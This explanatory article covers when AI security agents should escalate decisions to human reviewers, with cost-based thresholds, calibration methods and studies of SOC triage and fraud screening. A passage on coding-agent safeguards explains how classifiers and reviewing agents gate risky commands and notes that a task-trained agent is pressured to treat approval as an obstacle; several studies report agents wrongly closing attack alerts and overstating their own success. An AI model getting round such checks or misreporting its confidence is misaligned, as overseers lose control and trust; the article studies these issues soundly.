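# When AI security agents must hand decisions to people: confidence, transaction value and legal duty

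## What escalation means for an automated security agent

A security agent is software that investigates possible attacks or fraud and can act on what it finds, for example by closing an alert, holding a payment, cutting a computer off from the network or blocking a command that another program is about to run. Escalation means that the agent hands a decision to a person, called the reviewer. An escalation policy sets out which cases go to a reviewer and which the agent settles alone. Organisations need these policies because agents make serious mistakes and few organisations have enough people to check everything an agent looks at.

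### One payment and one alert

Suppose a bank customer orders a transfer of €1,800. She logs in with her own password and confirms the transfer on her phone, but the bank's detection rules flag it because she has never paid this account before and the amount is unusual for her. An agent checks her payment history and the bank's information on the receiving account, and estimates a 6% probability of fraud. It can release the money, refuse the payment, or hold it and pass the file to a human reviewer, who may phone the customer before deciding. A person can also check a sample of the payments the agent released, but by then the money has often gone.

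A customer's correct login is weak evidence that a payment is legitimate, because criminals may have talked the customer into sending the money. Payment Expert (2025) reported that this kind of fraud, called manipulation of the payer, made up more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers in Europe in 2024.

The alert comes from a real case that Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed from the logs of a US supercomputing centre in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through a username that had no password. Two minutes later, the server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds, which set off the first alert. An automatic blocking system stopped the attacker's scans of other machines inside the centre, but no automatic system dealt with the compromised server. It kept attacking outside machines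 and set off 1,100 alerts before an analyst recognised the incident and cut the server off at 07:11.

A person became involved in this case after three and a half hours. An agent with authority to isolate servers could have done so at 03:44, though based on only a single scanning alert. If it had needed permission, it would have had to wake somebody up.

### Where security agents work

An organisation's security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors its systems and investigates alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of work in which first-tier analysts triage alerts, closing each one or passing it to second-tier analysts to investigate. Agents now do part of the triage. Some also carry out containment, which limits an attack under way, for example by isolating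 a computer or blocking an address.

Closing an alert is riskier than escalating it, because a closed alert may get no further review. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common ways of organising a language-model agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack. The agents wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack-related alerts. They were much more likely to do so when their searches returned no records, although an empty result shows only that one search found nothing. The researchers then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision, and closing an alert takes stronger evidence than escalating it. This system missed 3.1% of the attack-related alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

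That 3.1% may not carry over to a live SOC. Of the 225 attack-related alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample, so a filter that forwarded every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2%. The result still supports making it harder to close an alert than to escalate it. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a triage system with a similar preference. The system runs each alert through one or more specialised investigations and escalates it if any of them finds reason to. This takes about two and a half minutes per alert.

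Banks use agents to screen payments for fraud and money laundering. Fraud screening happens while the payment waits, so the agent may have only seconds. Money-laundering screening looks for patterns across accounts and over longer periods, and often ends in a report to the authorities rather than a refused payment. Fraud is rare overall. It made up about 0.002% of transaction value in the European Economic Area in 2024, or €4.2 billion, according to the *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud*, from the European Union's banking regulator and the European Central Bank. The rate should be far higher among payments that a bank's own rules have flagged, and each bank has to measure its own.

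More recently, security agents have been used to check the actions of other software agents. Coding agents run commands as well as write programs, and some commands delete data or send it outside the company. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user to approve such commands one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that replaces these requests, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing inside the project need no check. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, judges most of the rest. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision. After a block, the agent tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks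 in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. A separate reviewing agent approves or refuses requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex works. After a refusal, Codex must find a safer path or ask the user. OpenAI separates the two agents because one trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. The person Codex asks is usually a developer busy with other work, whereas SOCs and banks employ people to review cases.

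### How a person takes part

When an agent needs approval before acting, it proposes a step and waits for a person to agree. An attacker can exploit the delay. Holding a payment while a reviewer reads the file is also an action that the agent takes without approval, and the customer may notice it.

In review after action, the agent acts at once and a person checks the step later, reversing it if it was wrong. This suits steps that people can undo. An isolated computer can rejoin the network quickly, but money sent to a criminal's account is seldom recovered. A closed alert falls in between, because an analyst can reopen it, but only if someone looks at it again.

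In a full handover, the agent stops and a person takes over both the investigation and the decision. Alerts escalated to a second-tier analyst often work this way. A policy can combine forms of escalation or switch between them. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking for approval after repeated blocks.

Escalation protects no one if the reviewer does not examine the decision. Automation complacency means that the person supervising an automated system checks it less. Automation bias means that a reviewer follows an automated recommendation instead of examining the evidence themselves. Alert fatigue means that a reviewer pays less attention to alerts after many that needed no action.

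### Confidence, errors and base rates

The agent's confidence, p, is the probability it gives that a case is an attack or a fraud. For the €1,800 transfer, p is 0.06. The agent is nearly certain that a case is harmless when p is 0.001 and nearly certain that it is harmful when p is 0.999. It is less certain at values in between, so a low p does not mean that the agent is unsure.

A security agent can miss an attack (a false negative) or treat a harmless case as harmful (a false positive, or false alarm). Reducing one error usually increases the other. In Claude Code's two-stage classifier, for example, the fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's own traffic and let through 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions. Adding a slower second stage to recheck blocked actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The dangerous set held only 52 actions,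 so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The base rate is the share of cases that are harmful, before the agent examines any of them. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues could link 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts to successful attacks, about 0.01%. Another 27% came from failed attacks. About 49% were benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation.

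When attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, and an agent flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless alerts. In a million alerts there are 100 attacks, of which the agent flags 99. It also flags 9,999 harmless alerts, so fewer than one flagged alert in a hundred is an attack. Ndichu and colleagues count this as a main cause of alert fatigue.

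### Alert volumes and how far teams automate

Published figures for daily alerts differ by orders of magnitude, and no standard benchmark exists, according to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security staff for the vendor Prophet Security, found a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation. The mean was near 1,000 because a few very large organisations pull it up. Techzine reported 2,992 a day for 2025, from a survey of 1,450 professionals by Vectra AI, another vendor. The supercomputing centre, with a SOC of nine people, had about 25,000 a day between late 2020 and mid-2022, and close to 14,000 after automatic blocking.

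Part of the spread probably comes from people counting different things. At the SOC that *SherAgent* (2026) describes, software filtered and deduplicated thousands of raw alerts a day, leaving hundreds that needed manual investigation. An escalation policy has to start from the number of alerts at the point where the agent takes over.

Even the smaller alert volumes are more than many teams can investigate. Kohgadai found a median investigation time of about 45 minutes. At that pace, 100 alerts take 75 hours, which would occupy eleven analysts for about seven hours each. Of the SOCs surveyed, 35% had fewer than ten full-time analysts. The average organisation left about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated, so without an agent, no one would have made a decision about them.

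Most teams nonetheless limit what AI can do without human approval. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 70% of security professionals said that AI in their SOC could act with human approval, 13% that it only recommended actions, and 14% that it could act independently. Threat analysts, who are closer to the work, were less likely to say it could act independently than chief information security officers were (9% versus 18%).

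Kohgadai's respondents reported giving AI more freedom than Darktrace's did. In Kohgadai's survey, 30% let AI carry out low-risk actions by itself, and another 13% also allowed medium-risk ones. None allowed full unsupervised autonomy, and 57% had a person review every verdict before closure. The gap between Darktrace's 14% and Kohgadai's 43% may be partly due to the wording, since Darktrace asked for one label for the whole SOC, while Kohgadai's categories separated actions by risk. Both companies sell AI security products, so they have a commercial interest in the findings.

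Trust also varies with the task. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports that 49% of surveyed practitioners were confident in AI acting without a person to classify threats, but only 30% were confident in it doing so to confirm that a threat is real. Just 7% of those using AI called their deployment fully autonomous.

### Three tests and a running example

A policy can decide whether to escalate a case by checking the agent's confidence, the transaction's value and any legal duty. Confidence measures doubt, and the costs of false alarms and missed threats determine how much doubt justifies a reviewer's time. Value measures how much money is at stake. A €400,000 payment with a 0.01 probability of fraud is probably genuine, but a mistake would be very expensive, whereas little depends on a €15 payment even at 0.5, where doubt is greatest. Where the law requires a person to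 decide, the agent must escalate regardless of confidence or amount.

A bank's payment-screening agent can carry the arithmetic. The figures are invented and round.

| Assumption | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Flagged payments the agent scores each day | 10,000 |
| Time and cost of one review | six minutes, €5 |
| Capacity of the ten reviewers together | 700 cases a day |
| Cost of releasing a fraud | the whole amount of the payment |
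| Cost of stopping a genuine payment | €20 |

The capacity assumes that each reviewer reads ten cases an hour for seven hours a day. The €20 covers the customer's complaint, the staff time to sort it out and some lost business. Counting the whole amount of a released fraud as a loss assumes that the bank recovers nothing and bears the loss itself, but in many real cases it loses less.

Reading all 10,000 payments would take 143 reviewers and cost €50,000 a day. Ten reviewers can read at most 7% of them, so the agent decides the other 9,300 or more alone. Releasing a fraudulent payment can also cost far more than stopping a genuine one. For the €1,800 transfer, one released fraud costs as much as stopping 90 genuine payments, while for a €20 payment the two mistakes cost the same.

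## Deriving a confidence threshold from the costs of error

In the simplest case, an agent triaging an alert can either close it or escalate it to an analyst. The agent makes a mistake if it closes an alert that came from an attack or escalates one that did not. It cannot be sure which kind of alert it has, but it can use p, its estimate of the probability of an attack, to compare the average costs of closing and escalating.

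### Closing or escalating an alert

Write M for the cost of a missed attack and F for the cost of a false alarm. Closing the alert costs M with probability p, so its average cost is pM. Escalating it costs F with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p)F. Escalating is cheaper when

pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed attack costs 10, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. To check this, suppose eleven alerts each have a p of 1/11. On average, one is an attack and ten are harmless. Closing them all costs 10 for the missed attack, and escalating them all costs 10 for the false alarms. At any higher p, escalating costs less than closing.

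Many systems use a threshold of 0.5 instead, which is right only if the two mistakes cost the same. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the cost-based threshold and explains that 0.5 comes from standard learning algorithms, which aim to minimize the number of errors and so give each one the same weight. As an example of a better decision, Elkan describes a bank declining a large card purchase that is most likely legitimate.

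Both costs can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one, but they also need the same baseline. Elkan warns that people often measure a lost opportunity against one baseline and a loss against another. A bank counts the same money twice if it records the lost fee as a cost of refusing a genuine payment and also records the fee as income when it releases one. The analyst's time is also easy to miscount, because escalation uses it even when the attack is real. If escalating always costs 1 and closing costs 10 when there is an attack, the threshold is 1/10, rather than the 1/11 that results from counting the cost of escalation only for false alarms. The difference is small here but grows as the two costs get closer.

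### Adding a reviewer

The payment-screening agent can release a payment, block it or send it to a reviewer. The rule for this kind of choice is usually called Chow's reject rule, after C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with deriving, in 1957, the best rule for a fixed cost of abstaining, and Chow analysed it further in 1970. "Reject" here means that the classifier declines to decide, so a "rejected" payment goes to a person and may well be released.

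This example uses a €100 payment and assumes for now that the reviewer always decides correctly. Releasing the payment costs €100p on average, blocking it costs €20(1 − p), and reviewing it costs €5 whatever p is.

| Probability of fraud, p | Release | Block | Review | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | €1.00 | €19.80 | €5.00 | Release |
| 0.05 | €5.00 | €19.00 | €5.00 | Release or review |
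| 1/6 | €16.67 | €16.67 | €5.00 | Review |
| 0.50 | €50.00 | €10.00 | €5.00 | Review |
| 0.75 | €75.00 | €5.00 | €5.00 | Review or block |
| 0.90 | €90.00 | €2.00 | €5.00 | Block |

Releasing and reviewing cost the same when 100p = 5, which gives p = 0.05. Blocking and reviewing cost the same when 20(1 − p) = 5, which gives p = 0.75. Reviewing is the cheapest option between those two values, which are the limits of the review range. If the bank had no reviewers, the agent would switch from releasing to blocking at p = 1/6, where 100p = 20(1 − p).

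The range is lopsided because releasing a fraud costs five times as much as stopping a genuine payment. A payment that is 94% likely to be genuine goes to a person, while one that is 80% likely to be fraudulent does not. A review saves the most, €11.67, at p = 1/6, because releasing and blocking both have high expected costs there. At p = 0.5, where the agent is least sure, a review saves €5 compared with blocking.

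Elkan's own figures for card purchases give a similar switching point. Refusing a genuine purchase costs $20, and approving one earns the bank 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20, since it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest. For a $100 purchase, the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud, p, reaches about 0.155.

A review is worthwhile only below a certain cost, and Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008) give the general condition in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*. In the bank's case, a review must cost less than 100 × 20 / (100 + 20), or €16.67. At €10 a review, the range shrinks to between 0.10 and 0.50. If each review took half an hour instead of six minutes, it would cost €25, and reviewing a €100 payment would not be worthwhile however unsure the agent was.

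Their formulas also allow the cost of a review to differ between genuine and fraudulent payments. Suppose the delay annoys a genuine customer enough to cost the bank another €2. The range for review then runs from about 0.07 to 0.72, so the agent releases and blocks slightly more payments without review.

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities of disease, one at which testing becomes worthwhile and a higher one at which the doctor should treat without testing. Both depend on the test's reliability and risk, just as the bank's thresholds would change if its reviewers made mistakes.

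*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applied the method to language-model agents that control robots and must carry out, ask about or refuse each instruction. It set the cost of carrying out an unsafe instruction at 20, refusing a clear one at 4, asking about an unsafe one at 2 and asking about a clear one at 1. With these costs, when the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should ask if the probability that it is unsafe is between about 5% and 60%. In tests on written household instructions with three small models, the method's average cost per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included telling the model the costs in its prompt. The advantage was less consistent in new settings, where the method's cost was significantly lower in about half of the comparisons and never significantly higher. The method also needed eleven model outputs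 per decision instead of one.

It is safer to have the agent report p and let ordinary code compare it with the thresholds than to write the costs into the agent's instructions and let it decide. Derner cites earlier studies in which stating the penalties for errors barely changed how often models abstained, or changed it in the right direction but by far too little. In another, a stated cost ratio improved escalation decisions mainly in models that reason before answering.

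Chow's rule deals only with doubt that shows up in p. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the evidence fits both answers, from novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. A model can give a new kind of attack a p of 0.001 because its training data included no such attack. No cost-based threshold would catch that, so an escalation policy needs a separate check for unfamiliar cases.

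### What "escalate below 90% confidence" means

Many policies tell an agent to escalate whenever its confidence is below some round number, such as 90%. The instruction is ambiguous, because "confidence" may mean the probability of an attack or the probability that the agent's verdict is correct. If the probability of an attack, p, is 0.02, the agent is 98% confident in the verdict "harmless". It therefore closes the case if the threshold applies to its verdict, but if the threshold applies to p, it escalates the case along with almost everything else in the queue.

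If the policy means confidence in the verdict, the agent escalates when p is between 0.10 and 0.90. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the version of Chow's rule with this symmetry, in which both kinds of error cost 1, abstaining costs c, and the classifier abstains when p lies between c and 1 − c. A 90% rule is therefore right if a missed attack and a false alarm cost the same and a review costs a tenth of either.

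Neither assumption holds for the €100 payment. At p = 0.08, the agent is 92% confident that the payment is genuine and releases it, at an average cost of €8, when a review would have cost €5. At p = 0.85, it is only 85% confident of fraud and asks for a €5 review, although blocking the payment would have cost €3 on average. The rule does worse on the €1,800 transfer with a 6% probability of fraud, which the agent releases with 94% confidence at an expected loss of €108.

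A 90% threshold might suit some other set of costs. But until someone states those costs, nobody can tell whether 90% is too strict or too lax, and raising it to 95% "to be safe" may only send reviewers more cases that the agent should have blocked.

Once the thresholds are set, the agent does not need an exact p for every case. With c at 0.2, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. For the €100 payment, the bank needs estimates that are accurate around 0.05 and 0.75. This kind of accuracy is called calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

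### A simulation on intrusion data

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested the cost-based threshold on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic labelled as benign or malicious. Their January 2026 simulation treats each record as one alert. They trained two standard classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest. They set the cost of a missed attack at 10 and the cost of a false alarm at 1.

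They compared three rules. The baseline escalates an alert when the classifier's raw score is at least 0.5. A stricter rule requires a raw score of at least 0.7 and represents analysts who act only on scores that look high. The cost-based rule first corrects the scores to match observed frequencies, then escalates an alert when the corrected score is at least 1/11.

| Classifier and rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
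| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, 1/11 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, 1/11 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Compared with the baseline, the cost-based rule cut the total cost by 83% for the logistic regression and 93% for the random forest, but it would have given analysts thousands more false alarms. The stricter rule was much worse for the logistic regression but slightly reduced the cost for the random forest, where it removed 4,353 false alarms and missed only 109 more attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir also report that the cost-based rule still had the lowest cost when they varied the cost ratio between 5:1 and 20:1.

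Each "analyst" in the simulation was a fixed threshold rather than a person, and the paper proposes a study with 40 people as future work. The results therefore show what would happen if people followed each rule exactly.

It is also hard to attribute the whole saving to the threshold, because the cost-based rule changed the scores as well. The logistic regression's results suggest that correcting the scores produced much of the saving. Moving from the baseline to the cost-based rule escalated another 21,407 attacks and 7,437 harmless alerts. Nearly three-quarters of these extra alerts were attacks, yet the classifier had given all of them raw scores below 0.5. With scores that far off, even an organisation that considered both errors equally bad would have gained from the change. A fourth rule, with corrected scores and a threshold of 0.5, would have separated the effect of the correction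 from that of the threshold.

The paper adds a safety rule that escalates any alert with a corrected score between 0.45 and 0.55, on the grounds that the classifier is unsure. The rule never changes a decision, because alerts with scores above 1/11 are already escalated.

Attacks are also far more common in this dataset than in a working SOC. The logistic regression missed 32,490 of them under the strict rule, whereas the supercomputing centre could link only about one alert in 13,000 to a successful attack. The base rate strongly affects p but not the threshold, which depends only on costs. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. If half of the training cases were attacks but only one alert in 10,000 is an attack in live use, a score of 0.9 converts to a probability of about 0.0009, far below 1/11. An organisation that used the threshold without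 this conversion would overwhelm its analysts with false alarms.

### When nobody knows what a missed attack costs

The main objection to this approach is that M is unknown. An organisation can estimate the cost of a false alarm from its analysts' pay and time. *From Hype to ROI*, for example, assumes that a medium-severity alert takes 30 minutes, split evenly between first-tier and second-tier analysts who cost $59 and $78 an hour, which comes to about $34 per alert. A missed attack may cost nothing if the attacker gives up or another control stops the intrusion, but it may also cost millions.

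With the cost of a false alarm fixed at 1, the threshold moves like this:

| Cost of a missed attack | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |

The objection has force because raising the cost tenfold, from 10 to 100, lowers the threshold by a factor of about nine. Likewise, in Derner's robot example, raising the cost of carrying out an unsafe instruction from 10 to 100, with the other costs unchanged, lowers the risk at which the robot should start asking from 11% to 1%.

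Using the cost of a full breach for M makes the threshold too low to be useful. *From Hype to ROI* cites an average of $10.22 million for a breach in the United States. If a false alarm costs $34, the threshold is about one in 300,000, and the agent would escalate nearly everything. Most missed alerts do not lead to a breach, so M should be the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that a missed attack turns into one. If that chance is one in 1,000, M is $10,220 and the threshold is about 0.3%. If it is one in 10,000, the threshold is about 3%. An organisation can use its past incidents to argue about these chances, which is easier than arguing about the threshold directly.

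The uncertainty about M also affects fewer decisions than the table suggests. If M is between 10 and 100, the agent should close every alert with a p below 0.99% and escalate every alert above 9.1%, whatever the exact value of M. Only the decisions on alerts in between depend on that value, and the organisation can count those alerts. If there are few, it can escalate them all without estimating M more precisely.

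If there are many, it helps to compare the two possible mistakes. For an alert with a p of 0.05, escalating costs 0.95 on average, while closing costs 0.5 if M is 10 and 5 if M is 100. Escalating when M is 10 therefore costs 0.45 more than closing, and closing when M is 100 costs 4.05 more than escalating. An organisation with enough analysts should escalate unless it is fairly sure that M is 10.

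Uncertainty about the cost of a released fraud affects only the lower end of the bank's review range. If releasing a fraudulent €100 payment really costs €1,000, because the criminals go on to empty the account, the lower threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.005. If the bank recovers most of the money and loses only €10, the threshold rises to 0.5. Either change greatly alters how many payments the agent releases without review. The agent should still block the same payments, because the upper threshold of 0.75 comes from comparing the €5 cost of a review with the €20 cost of stopping a genuine payment.

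Researchers have looked for rules that don't require stating costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits how often the classifier may abstain, with separate limits for positive and negative cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses a model in which the classifier decides as many cases as it can while keeping its error rate on those cases below a target. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* caps the share of cases that the classifier may pass on, which suits an organisation limited mainly by its number of reviewers. Each approach replaces an unknown cost with a limit that someone has to choose, and a system can meet a badly chosen limit without being useful. Tsegai and colleagues point out, for example, that a system that dismisses every alert gives analysts no work but misses every attack.

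Choosing a threshold directly still involves a judgment about relative costs, because any threshold t for closing or escalating implies that a missed attack costs (1 − t)/t times as much as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.09 implies that it costs about ten times as much. A threshold of 0.7, the figure in the simulation's stricter rule, implies that it costs less than half as much, which few security managers would endorse.

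## Checking whether the agent's confidence can be relied on

Thresholds based on costs work only if the agent is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 5% of the payments it scores at 0.05 are fraudulent. A bank can check this by grouping past payments with known outcomes by the probability the agent gave at the time, and counting the frauds in each group.

Here is an invented check on 10,000 payments of €100 each. To keep it short, the agent uses only ten different probabilities.

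| Stated probability of fraud | Payments | Frauds | Observed frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,250 | 185 | 2% |
| 3% | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| 6% | 150 | 21 | 14% |
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 35% | 50 | 21 | 42% |
| 50% | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 70% | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| 85% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 98% | 50 | 42 | 84% |

This agent's probabilities are too extreme. The low ones are too low and the high ones are too high.

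Researchers often summarise such a table by its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of cases. Here it is only 1.7 percentage points, because 9,250 payments are in the first row, where the gap is one point. The large gaps are in the rows that determine which payments go to a reviewer, so a low average error does not show that the agent's confidence is reliable for that decision.

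### What the error does to the review range

For a €100 payment, a review is the cheapest option when the real probability of fraud is between 5% and 75%. If the bank applies those limits to the agent's stated probabilities, it sends reviewers the 450 payments in the 6% to 70% rows.

The agent releases the 200 payments it scores at 3%, which costs an average of €9 per payment, compared with €5 for a review. It also blocks the 50 payments it scores at 85%, but 40% of them are genuine, so blocking costs an average of €8 per payment. Reviewing all 250 payments would have saved €950. With accurate probabilities, the bank would review 700 payments instead of 450.

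Small groups leave some doubt about the true fraud rates. The 85% row has 30 frauds among 50 payments, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. That whole range is below 75%, so the case for reviewing those payments still holds.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling corrects scores with a smooth curve. The bank converts each stated probability to odds, takes the logarithm, multiplies it by one number, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability. It chooses the two numbers that make the corrected probabilities best fit the known outcomes. If those numbers are 0.5 and 0, a stated 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1), and a stated 10% becomes 25%.

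Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower risk. The bank sorts the cases by score, groups them, and replaces each score with the observed fraud rate in its group. If a group has a higher fraud rate than the next group up, the bank merges the two. In the table, the 35% row has more frauds than the 50% row, so both become 40%, because together they have 40 frauds in 100 payments. The method can fit errors of any shape, but with few frauds it also fits chance variation in the data.

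Either method needs cases that were not used to train the agent, and the test should use cases from a later period. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) fits both corrections on validation data and then checks them on later transactions. The bank also has to repeat this work when it replaces the model, because the same score from a new model can mean something different.

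The known outcomes needed to check an agent's confidence are hard to get. Customers report many of the fraudulent payments that a bank lets through, but a genuine payment that the bank blocked may stay in its records as a fraud. An alert that an agent closed has no known outcome unless somebody audits closed cases.

### Scores from classifiers

A security agent can take its p from a classifier's score, from a language model's own statement, or from the agreement among repeated runs. Classifiers are the easiest to correct, because they give the same score to the same input and can score thousands of old cases with little computation. But they do still need correcting. *Leakage Safe Graph Features* notes that random forests, which combine many decision trees, are often miscalibrated. The raw scores in the intrusion simulation were also miscalibrated.

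### What language models say about their own confidence

A language model will give a probability if asked, but it generates the number as it does any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often the models' own answers are right.

Measurements of agents mostly show overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked them to review the results. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted an average success rate of 73% and achieved 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. When the reviewing agent was told to look for bugs, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from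 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), a newer comparison, found smaller gaps for a stronger model. It asked three models to predict their success at command-line tasks before starting. On two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 and 15 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The same stated confidence can therefore be far more reliable from one model than from another.

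An overconfident agent can make bad decisions even when it weighs gains and losses correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models could accept or decline programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs. Some models became more cautious after seeing their failures, and others barely changed.

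Recalibration corrects a consistent bias in a model's confidence scores, but it doesn't make them better at separating good cases from bad ones. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling cut the calibration error for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.01. Yet the model gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that answered "35%" to every task would have been perfectly calibrated in those tests, because that was the success rate, but its scores wouldn't have helped anyone choose which results to check. An escalation policy needs scores that are calibrated and also separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

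Other results are more encouraging. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found agents' stated confidence useful for ranking cases, though too high to read as a probability without correction. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched its eventual results. The agent got better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not clearly better at telling a bad attempt from a good one at the same task. That would be enough for a SOC to route difficult kinds of alert to people, but not to identify individual investigations that went wrong.

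*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports much better calibration. Panels of language models estimated how often various AI models succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. The panels had other results from the same benchmark when they predicted the held-out ones. Estimating a success rate from similar results is easier than judging one's own work on a single case, but the finding suggests that an agent should see how often similar alerts proved to be attacks.

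In a long investigation, well-calibrated confidence at each step isn't enough to show how likely the whole chain is to be right. Suppose an agent correctly reports a 95% chance of being right at each of ten steps. If the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 60% of the time. If they always occur together, it is right 95% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures calibration at several points in a run. In its tests on four models, stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence in the later steps.

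Nearly all of these studies concern whether an agent will complete a task, which is closer to confidence in a verdict than to the probability of an attack. There is less evidence from security work, and it is older. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 full-length threat reports and found that they were overconfident and gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question twice. Giving the models examples or training them further only partly helped. An organisation has to measure calibration on its own alerts.

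### Agreement among repeated runs

Another approach is to run the agent several times and use the share of runs that reach the same verdict as its confidence. This detects verdicts that depend on chance, but it misses mistakes the agent makes every time.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question from each model. Agreement among a model's answers correlated only weakly with correctness. On the science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step, the figure was 28%. Newer models may do better on such questions than these 2025 models, but a bank that treated 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right would be making an untested assumption.

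Using different models does not guarantee independent assessments either. In 87% of tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### ALERT-BENCH and the empty search

Tsegai and colleagues built the ALERT-BENCH test for the alert-triage experiment described earlier. Each agent starts from a single alert and must find the evidence itself by searching recorded logs. All five agent designs they compared used GPT-4.1.

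The simplest design, which made a few searches and decided in one pass, missed the fewest attacks, at 40.4%. Taking a majority vote of three investigations raised the miss rate to 54.2%. Two other designs reviewed their own decisions. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and the other corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

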